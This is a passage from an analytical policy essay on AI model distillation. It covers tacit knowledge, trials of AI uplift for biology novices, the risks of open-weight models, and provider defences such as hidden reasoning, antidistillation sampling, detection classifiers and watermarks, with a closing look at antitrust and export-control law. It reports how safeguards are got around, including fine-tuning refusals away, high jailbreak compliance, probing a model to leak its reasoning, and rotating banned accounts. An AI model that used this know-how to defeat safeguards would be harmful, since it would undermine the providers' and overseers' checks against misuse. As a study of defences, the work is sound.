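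Individual skill is only part of her explanation. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book, describe how rigid planning and secrecy in the Soviet programme led staff to follow "correct" procedures and even fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and low priority. The Soviet programme failed only in part, however, since it still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Eden asks whether the argument will hold now that gene-editing tools have made some difficult laboratory work much easier.

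### What a teacher model can pass on

In distillation, the teacher model, the engineers who train the student model and the person who uses the student may each have tacit knowledge, and that knowledge passes on differently in each case.

A model's skill is tacit in a fairly literal sense, because it is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read as instructions. A teacher model can explain sensibly how to debug a program, but training a student model on that explanation alone would not make it good at debugging. The student improves by imitating thousands of worked examples, which is roughly how Collins thinks people acquire abilities they can't explain.

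Distillation therefore looks more like an apprenticeship than like reading a paper. The laser builders had a few visits and phone calls, whereas a student's developer can send a teacher millions of requests, vary them, and come back whenever the student fails. The teacher can also find mistakes in the student's own work, as GPT-5.5 did for Ishmam and Marino, so nobody has to know in advance what to ask. This deals with mismatched salience as a laboratory visit does, by having the expert watch the learner.

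Other kinds of tacit knowledge also have rough counterparts in teaching between models. A provider that hides its model's reasoning and token probabilities withholds something like tricks of the trade. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to them, resembles the way visitors absorb habits without noticing.

But however many questions the developer asks, the student learns only what the teacher's outputs show. GPT-5.3-Codex may have taught so badly in the comparison by Raoof and colleagues because its reasoning was hidden.

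How much tacit knowledge matters depends on the field. In programming, the finished work is text that a computer can check, so a model's outputs can contain nearly all the knowledge needed. Much of offensive cybersecurity is similar. In laboratory biology, the model is trained on what people have written about growing cells but has never grown any, like the go-betweens who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. A student model trained on its answers is one step further removed from the laboratory work.

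The comparison with apprentices understates the danger in one respect. MacKenzie argues that tacit knowledge can die out if its holders retire without training successors, because it can't be stored in a document or a computer file. But a student model's skills are stored in its weights, which are a computer file. Anyone with the file can copy those skills exactly, as often as they like, with no further teaching.

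According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's 2010 book, Collins has since argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual, and that this is why people can read social situations and machines can't. Language models complicate that view because they learn from an enormous amount of what people have written to each other.

### What the student's engineers need to know

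Training a good student model takes know-how that the teacher's answers don't contain. Guha and colleagues needed many controlled comparisons to work out which teachers, questions and filters to use. A company could collect a hundred million exchanges with Claude and waste most of them by getting these choices wrong.

Some of this know-how is available in papers, and employees who change jobs take some of it with them, which export-control law may treat as a transfer of technology. Models are also beginning to supply it. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help build its training systems. When engineers consult the teacher model this way, what they learn never appears in the student's training data.

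The leading Chinese developers have plenty of expertise, as DeepSeek showed with R1, so a lack of know-how is probably a smaller obstacle for them than a lack of computing power. It would be a much bigger obstacle for a small group hoping to make a frontier model from a large stock of Claude's answers.

A rival can also learn from a model without receiving any answers from it, and controls on distillation cannot prevent this. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, other laboratories learned that training a model to reason at length was worth the effort, much as the first nuclear test showed other countries that a bomb would work.

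### The dispute over biological misuse

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that even if a student model had all its teacher's knowledge of biology, its user would still lack the skills needed to make biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments are flawed because they assume that making these weapons requires tacit knowledge.

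Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also cite past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses. They argue that if people can write the steps down, and a determined amateur can follow them, then a model can supply the steps and help when something goes wrong. Separately, they think benchmarks overlook how much AI could help both beginners and people with some skill. They are arguing against conclusions like that of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review that found no immediate risk from the models of its time.

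The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it looks. Chemical reactions are more predictable than living organisms, a difference Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. And a documented procedure may not be enough to reproduce a result, as readers of the early laser articles discovered.

Brent and McKelvey make a stronger argument about the limits of what the historical programmes can prove. Most were run by states that wanted large quantities and reliable weapons, and a terrorist might settle for much less. Aum Shinrikyo is a closer match for a terrorist group using AI. It failed with biological weapons, but its members had no AI model to consult when an experiment went wrong. The dispute is about how much such help is worth, which researchers can test.

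### Trials with novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, tested people with little biological training on tasks that need only a computer. Some could use language models and the rest had only the ordinary internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports these average scores:

| Test | Internet only | With language models |
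|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| All tests, after statistical adjustment | About 5% | Over 17% |

The paper describes the overall result as 4.16 times greater accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, which is still a large effect. On several tests, using models brought novices close to human experts or past them.

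The other trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or rely on the internet. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented a workflow in reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from its genetic material.

About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without ($p = 0.059$). Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that success was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

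The two trials fit the theory of tacit knowledge well, since models helped novices answer questions a great deal but helped much less, if at all, with laboratory work. But the laboratory trial can't rule out substantial help. The plausible effect ranges from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many, and so few people finished the workflow that a moderate effect would have been hard to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in reassuring results, helped fund the trial, although the researchers registered their plans in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

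The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind current ones. A newer model that can watch the lab bench through a camera might teach some of the skills that have to be demonstrated, and the trial is poor evidence on whether it could.

The danger also extends beyond novices working alone. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should state exactly which potential attackers they have in mind, and proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trained biologist with a good laboratory already has the hands-on skills that the novices lacked, so a model's written advice could remove their last obstacle. Neither trial measured this.

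### Open-weight models on tests of biological know-how

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm someone could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and not to refuse requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

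On a test of tacit biological knowledge, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 and about the same as Kimi K2. On questions about planning and carrying out biological attacks, all three Chinese models scored within the margin of error of gpt-oss. The models did much worse at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where they fell far short of human experts.

SecureBio, an independent non-profit, ran four further tests. The specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. So in mid-2025, anyone could download a Chinese model whose knowledge of hazardous biology was only slightly behind that of a leading closed model.

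OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. These results also understate how dangerous the Chinese models could be, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give them the special training. Those models' successors are much more capable, so the 2025 scores are best treated as a minimum.

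A written test of tacit knowledge is slightly odd, because if an examiner can mark the answer, somebody has already put that knowledge into words. Such a test covers obscure tips that experts usually pass on in person, which Collins would probably count as concealed knowledge or as habits that scientists have since recognised and explained. It can't measure whether someone has steady hands or would notice that a culture looks wrong. A model that scores highly can put more of the expert's knowledge into words, which lowers the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described but doesn't remove it.

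These tests also don't show where the Chinese models' knowledge came from. Every developer has access to biology papers, and distillation seems to transfer facts less readily than methods of reasoning.

### Why safeguards need not pass to the student

A company that sells access to a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, screens prompts and replies with separate programs, and watches for suspicious accounts, which it can close. Of these safeguards, only the refusals normally appear in the text that a customer collects. A developer preparing that text for training has good reason to delete them, because a refusal contains nothing useful about mathematics or code.

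The student therefore has whatever safeguards its own developer gives it. Learning from a teacher doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. In the experiment by König and colleagues, the students of an unaltered teacher stayed almost as safe as the original models. But a developer that starts from a base model with no safety training can't count on a teacher's helpful answers to provide safeguards.

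A teacher's refusals keep some dangerous material out of the student's training data, since the student can't copy an answer the teacher never gives. But the student can still gain general ability, which a user can apply to harmful ends. In January 2026, researchers reported that training on a strong model's harmless outputs can increase a student's ability to do harmful things.

Government tests suggest that the difference in safeguards is large. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is probably because DeepSeek put less effort into safety training, rather than because distillation removed safeguards. The agency belongs to one side of the dispute,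 but bias is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

If a developer publishes the weights, even well-trained refusals offer limited protection. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with modest further training, and the model kept its general ability. They note that others have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Keeping dangerous subjects out of pre-training is harder to reverse, but OpenAI's attempt had little visible effect. The company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, and gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

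Copying the teacher's refusals into the student would prevent mostly casual misuse. Safeguards outside the model, such as screening and account checks, are the hardest for a determined user to defeat, but they work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. A Chinese company that offered a distilled model only through its own API could use these safeguards too.

### Weights that nobody can recall

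People who download a model can alter it, run it on their own machines and pass it on. Its developer can't monitor how they use it, moderate their requests or take it back. Zhang points out that if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its provider can tighten its filters, withdraw access or switch it off.

That difference would matter less if tests before release were reliable. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still respond if its doubts prove justified, an option the developer of an open-weight model with the same abilities would not have.

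A model's size gives some protection. A model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs far more memory than a personal computer has, so a small group would have to rent machines or use a hosting company, which might notice what the group was doing. Distillation can remove this obstacle. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's skill in mathematics and can run on a single powerful workstation.

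Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it, lets defenders use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and reduces the control a few companies have over the technology. Because of these benefits, developers and governments often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because Chinese open-weight models were already about as capable in biology.

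This standard is sensible for a single decision, but the risks added by a series of such decisions can accumulate. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, even when the series as a whole has made a dangerous ability available to anyone with a computer, rather than only through a few closed systems. Distillation can speed this up by helping open-weight developers keep closer to closed models. Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by six months to a year, which is roughly how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new ability from becoming widely available. For this purpose, the value of a control that slows distillation depends on how many months it adds to that lag.

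## Choosing controls at the provider: access, outputs and detection

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts and traffic, and subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. They advised the companies to compare evidence with other model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one API. A provider also has to decide who may use a model and how much of the model's reasoning the API returns.

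### Who may use the model

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In February it also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes people exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts. An identity check makes each account more expensive to open, so a distiller has to spend more than the price of a new email address to replace a banned one.

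These measures have not kept determined distillers out. Resellers opened thousands of accounts under false identities, some with stolen payment cards or other customers' API keys. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Honest students and small companies also face more checks, and ordinary programmers in China can't buy Claude from Anthropic at all. The regional limit probably helps keep the resellers in business, which lets distillers hide their traffic among that of the resellers' other customers.

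Withholding the strongest models from general sale has a better record. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. At the government's request, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In September Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and every campaign it had found since February targeted models on general sale. A provider can report only the attempts it notices, but unusual traffic is much easier to notice among a few known customers.

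A major drawback of holding back the best model is that everyone else goes without it, including people who would use it to find flaws in their own software. The protection also lasts only until a competitor sells a comparable model. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The Forum's members have an interest in that claim. But if the lead is that short, holding a model back for three months could extend it considerably, provided Chinese developers depend on the newest models as teachers.

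### Concealing the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of their reasoning models' working instead of the full trace. Anthropic has published one measurement of how much this helps. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defences (许, 2026), student models trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

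How well the defence worked depends on the students' score before training, which the report does not give. If they started at 60%, training on summaries still produced 58% of the gain from full traces, but if they started at 70%, it produced only 17%.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn a lot from summaries. Allouah and colleagues trained a small Llama model on commercial "traces" that were summaries of this kind, which raised its score on school word problems by more than 50 points. The test was easy and the student model was weak, so the result may not carry over to harder work.

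When a provider hides a model's reasoning, honest users can't check how the model reached an answer, and developers get less help in finding out why an agent failed.

Hiding a model's reasoning also fails if a customer can get the model to write it out in the reply. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory based a larger campaign on those that worked.

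Anthropic has since restricted how customers can handle the reasoning record. API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the conversation history that Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 receive, and older Claude models cannot read these models' reasoning. Some developers had to change their software as a result.

### Altering the responses

A provider can also alter its answers to a suspected distiller so that the student model learns less from them. A distiller whose account is blocked knows to open another, whereas subtly altered answers might spoil a training set before anyone notices. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that the API was inserting descriptions of non-existent tools into some sessions.

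No one has published a measurement of how well such alterations work on real distillers. The agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the text they collect to detect countermeasures. Altering answers by mistake also does more harm than a mistaken block, because a wrongly suspected customer gets poorer answers without knowing it and has no reason to appeal.

Researchers have studied one kind of alteration in detail. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token, so that the text remains useful to a reader but is worse for training. The provider can't know which student will train on the text, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. If $u$ is a possible next token, the altered probabilities are

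$$P_{\text{released}}(u) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(u)\, e^{\lambda g(u)}, \qquad g(u) = \left\langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{proxy}}(u) \right\rangle$$

$\theta$ stands for the proxy's weights and $L$ for its loss on the kind of task the provider wants to protect. Each $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results to get $g(u)$. This total is positive when training on $u$ would make the proxy worse at the task. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves the teacher unchanged.

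The method approximates $g$ by comparing two versions of the proxy, because calculating it exactly for every token would take too long. One version is normal, and the other has its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse. The method boosts tokens to which the worse version assigns a higher probability than the normal one does.

Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 to two sensible ways to continue a solution. If $\lambda g$ is −0.4 for the first and +0.4 for the second, the released probabilities become about 0.51 and 0.49. Over hundreds of tokens, such shifts make the traces poorer training material, but they also cause the teacher to make more mistakes. According to Libon and colleagues' summary of the original tests, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%.

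### Defences against a student that adapts

Those tests assumed that the student's developer trains on everything exactly as it arrives. Allouah and colleagues argue that no serious distiller would do that, and they describe the contest as a game:

$$\min_{\text{released model}} \;\; \max_{\text{student's selection}} \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

The value $v(x,y)$ measures how much the student would gain from training on response $y$ to prompt $x$. The provider moves first and makes the average value as low as it can while keeping the released model close enough to the original to remain useful. The student's developer then concentrates on the most valuable responses, but can't use ones the teacher never gave. Both limits are expressed as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another and are also used in distillation.

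For any given $v$, the provider's best move is to multiply the probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda v}$. Estimating $v$ from the proxy's gradients leads to antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper estimate, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the proxy. This gives a defence they call Product-of-Experts:

$$P_{\text{released}} \propto P_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; P_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

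The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the proxy gets. The formula makes text less likely when the strong model gives it a high probability and the weak model gives it a low one, because that text probably contains what a student has yet to learn.

They tested both defences with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student:

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that trains on everything equally | Student that adapts | Time to generate text |
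|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | about 57% | 56.7% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and appeared to lower the student's by 23. When the student adapted, its score fell by only about 5 points. Even this may overstate the defence's effect, because the adapting student sent no extra requests and only made better use of what it already had.

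The defence makes the service much worse for honest users. The teacher's error rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 17.9%, and each answer took nearly three times as long to generate. Product-of-Experts was faster, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its reasoning easier to follow (the model's ratings roughly agreed with a person's on a sample of 30 traces), but it caused slightly more errors. Few providers would accept either method's drawbacks for all their customers. Applying the defence only to suspected distillers would spare most customers, but its value would then depend on how well the provider identifies distillers.

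All of these results come from small models and mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how well either defence would protect a frontier model's work as an agent.

### Stating what a defence is meant to withstand

Libon and colleagues argue that no one can say whether a defence works without first specifying the distiller. They propose describing the distiller in three parts. The query budget, $Q$, is the number of requests it can send. The data budget, $D$, is the number of different questions it has. The interface profile, $P$, covers what customers can send to the API, what the provider does to the model's output, and what customers get back.

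Separating the two budgets matters because they are limited by different things. Good questions on a specialised subject are hard to write, whereas extra requests take only money and the effort to get around the provider's limits.

The group retested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K questions, with the same models as before, to show how much these assumptions matter. They considered only settings where the teacher still answered at least 70% of questions correctly.

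| What the distiller can do | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| One request per question, training on the text as it arrives | At the stronger settings, worse than with no teaching |
| The same, with simple cleaning of the text | Better than with no teaching at every setting |
| Two or more requests per question, with cleaning | Nearly full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| Up to four requests per question, and one more input option | Nearly full recovery at every setting |

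Some APIs offer the extra option in the last row, though Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models. A provider could therefore choose a defence based on a published test and lose most of the benefit because of an unrelated feature of its own API.

Libon and colleagues also suggest that $Q$ should be at least the number of requests an ordinary customer would need. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate raises that number, because honest customers have to ask again when an answer is wrong. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and attempts are independent, a customer needs about 1.4 requests for each correct answer. A test that allows the distiller fewer requests than this overstates how well the defence works. When the group set the distiller's budget by this rule, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings.

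An evaluator who is told that a defence "cuts distillation by 40%" should therefore ask for $Q$, $D$ and $P$, and for the student's score before training. Account limits and altered responses also depend on each other. Antidistillation sampling works reasonably well only while the distiller can make few requests, and a provider can't enforce that limit on a distiller with 20,000 accounts.

### Finding distillers in the traffic

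A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and subscriptions whose usage is far out of proportion to their price.

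Some honest customers fit these patterns too. A university testing a model on a benchmark sends thousands of similar questions, and a new company may use its whole allowance on the first day. A reseller can also weaken the pattern by mixing a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic also screens individual requests for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to 许, its two-stage classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to that of the company's filter against biological weapons. Even at such a low rate, many of the blocked requests could be legitimate if extraction attempts are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts, and that the classifier blocks 900 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of the legitimate requests, or 999, then more than half of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

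Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that a sufficiently accurate filter blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that an honest customer can therefore pay for a request and receive nothing. Anthropic also sets stricter limits on accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

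Controls also cost the provider revenue in the short run, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic acknowledges giving up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $10 million.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that these measures together have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 provides some outside support for the reduction. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction would be smaller if distillers are using a method it has missed.

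Collecting less data also doesn't mean a proportionally smaller gain. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had been cut by 99%, about 1.5 million would have remained. Raoof and colleagues doubled a student's score on agent tasks with a fifteenth as many transcripts. The most informative measure of a control would be the score of a student trained on the data distillers can still collect.

### Watermarks that reach the student

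Account records show who collected a model's text, but not whether anyone trained on it. A watermark can help with the second question. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens afresh at each step, and the provider makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of tokens would be green by chance, and $G$ of the $T$ tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

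$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a 400-token text with 52.5% green tokens gives $z = 1$. A score at least that high occurs by chance about one time in six. The same percentage over 10,000 tokens gives $z = 5$, and a score at least that high occurs by chance about one time in 3.5 million.

A student trained on such text picks up a faint preference for the same green tokens. Sander and colleagues (2024) named this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. With access to the student's weights, they could detect training on watermarked instructions even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a p-value below 0.00001. Many of the disputed Chinese models are open-weight, so investigators could test them with the same access.

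Xu and colleagues (2026) later developed antidistillation fingerprinting, which uses a proxy student model to choose marks that a real student is more likely to absorb. But Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a developer who expects a watermark can remove it from the student and still keep much of what the student learned. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the provider's outputs.

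A positive result is much stronger evidence than a model calling itself Claude, because an investigator can calculate the chance of a false alarm. The calculation has to account for the number of tests. Checking 1,000 innocent models at a threshold of one in 100,000 gives about a 1% chance of at least one false accusation. Outsiders who want to confirm the finding also need the secret key, or a neutral party that holds it.

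Even a certain watermark match would show only that marked text entered the training data. The developer might have found the text on a public website, and the test can't measure how much it improved the student. Watermarking has little effect on ordinary users, because the provider changes only the choice between similar words. Computer code and arithmetic carry a weaker mark because they leave few acceptable alternatives, and they are among the skills distillers want most. The public case against Chinese developers rests on account records, not watermarks.

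### Sharing evidence, and the limits of antitrust law

A campaign that spreads its requests across several companies may look small to each one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. They could usefully exchange account details, network addresses, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts, short codes that let companies find matching prompts without revealing the text.

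So far the sharing has been limited. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing detection and had not yet discussed countermeasures. He attributed this to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Smaller companies and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, are not members, so they take no part in these exchanges.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that exchanging narrow security information would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers would have to examine each exchange, which is slow when a distiller can change accounts in hours. An agreement to withhold new models from the public is riskier, because a court might treat it as a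 restriction on output, which can be illegal whatever its purpose. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. A bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026 would do the same for serious AI security risks, including distillation by China that significantly threatens national security. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address such a risk, and notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. The Just Security article supporting the bill comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors.

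Others suspect that companies want protection from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned their sincerity in asking for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called a request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development.

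These objections apply to agreements to slow development, not to sharing information about fraudulent accounts. The July bill would protect both, so opposition to the agreements could also delay the less controversial information sharing. With sharing, a customer whom one provider wrongly flags could lose access to several providers at once.

### Teaching that one provider cannot stop

Controls on accounts have little effect on transcripts that a developer buys from someone else, as SenseTime did. The original customers are often real people doing ordinary work, so their requests are varied and a search for repetitive prompts finds nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, resellers offer Claude at 90% off and record their customers' exchanges, and datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning of unclear origin already circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *US frontier AI companies warn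 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls such purchases "an elusive vector" that is harder to stop than direct campaigns.

Controls that affect the text are more useful here. A reseller can't sell the full reasoning if the API never returned it. A watermark remains in a resold transcript, although it can't identify the buyer until someone tests the buyer's model. Banning resellers reduces the supply of new transcripts but doesn't affect those already sold.

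The provider of an open-weight teacher has no part in the process, because the student's developer runs the teacher on its own computers and needs no account. Guha, Raoof, Hong and their colleagues found that open-weight teachers often do as well, or nearly as well, as the best closed models. When access to a closed model becomes difficult, a developer can switch to an open one and may lose little.

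If one laboratory distils Claude and publishes the resulting weights, other developers can also use that model as a teacher without going through Anthropic. Abilities taken from American models already spread between laboratories this way, according to an analysis of China's AI industry cited in Just Security. The first successful distiller therefore matters far more than later ones, and a provider that blocks nine out of ten may only delay the spread until the tenth releases its model. Blocking is similarly limited when distillers can switch providers, as Moonshot reportedly did by turning to models from Google and Meta when access to others became harder.

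## Applying export-control law to model teaching

A provider's terms bind its customers, but not a data vendor who resells those customers' transcripts. Export controls could in principle reach further, because American law can still apply to a controlled item when one foreign owner transfers it to another. The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department writes and enforces through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under powers that Congress granted in 2018. The EAR already cover some kinds of teaching between people. Whether they cover teaching between models depends on a few definitions, which the department stretched considerably in June 2026.

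### Technology, release and export

An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the rules to every item in the United States and every American item abroad, with certain exclusions. Covered items that aren't on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99. They can be exported to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or certain named buyers, or for certain military uses.

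"Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Many entries on the control list cover only the information responsible for an item's controlled performance. The definition of technology includes the word "models", which can't have meant language models because it has been there since at least 1996, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

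Under section 734.13, an export is either shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. American permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

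Section 734.15 defines a release as either an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. According to guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, a foreign researcher in the United States can operate a controlled instrument without a licence, but may need one to receive technology that explains how the instrument works.

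The exclusions from the EAR are broad. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology or software that is "published," meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. The training recipe that Guha and colleagues published for OpenThoughts is therefore not subject to the EAR, but a similar recipe that a company keeps private is.

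### Know-how that travels with people

The deemed-export rule exists because people can learn about a technology in the United States and take that knowledge home. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives demonstrations and oral briefings as examples of deemed exports. Collins similarly found that the laser builders learned from visits and phone calls what the journal articles had left out. The older definition of release in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also covered applying abroad the personal knowledge or technical experience that someone had gained in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote the definitions, and the current text has no such clause.

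The rule dates from 1994, and its record is poor. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 applications for deemed-export licences in a year and rejected three. To find unlicensed transfers, officials screened visa applications from abroad, but not applications from people already in the country who were changing their immigration status. They also did little to check whether companies followed their licence conditions. The department's inspector general warned in 2004 that the controls might not stop sensitive technology from reaching foreign nationals.

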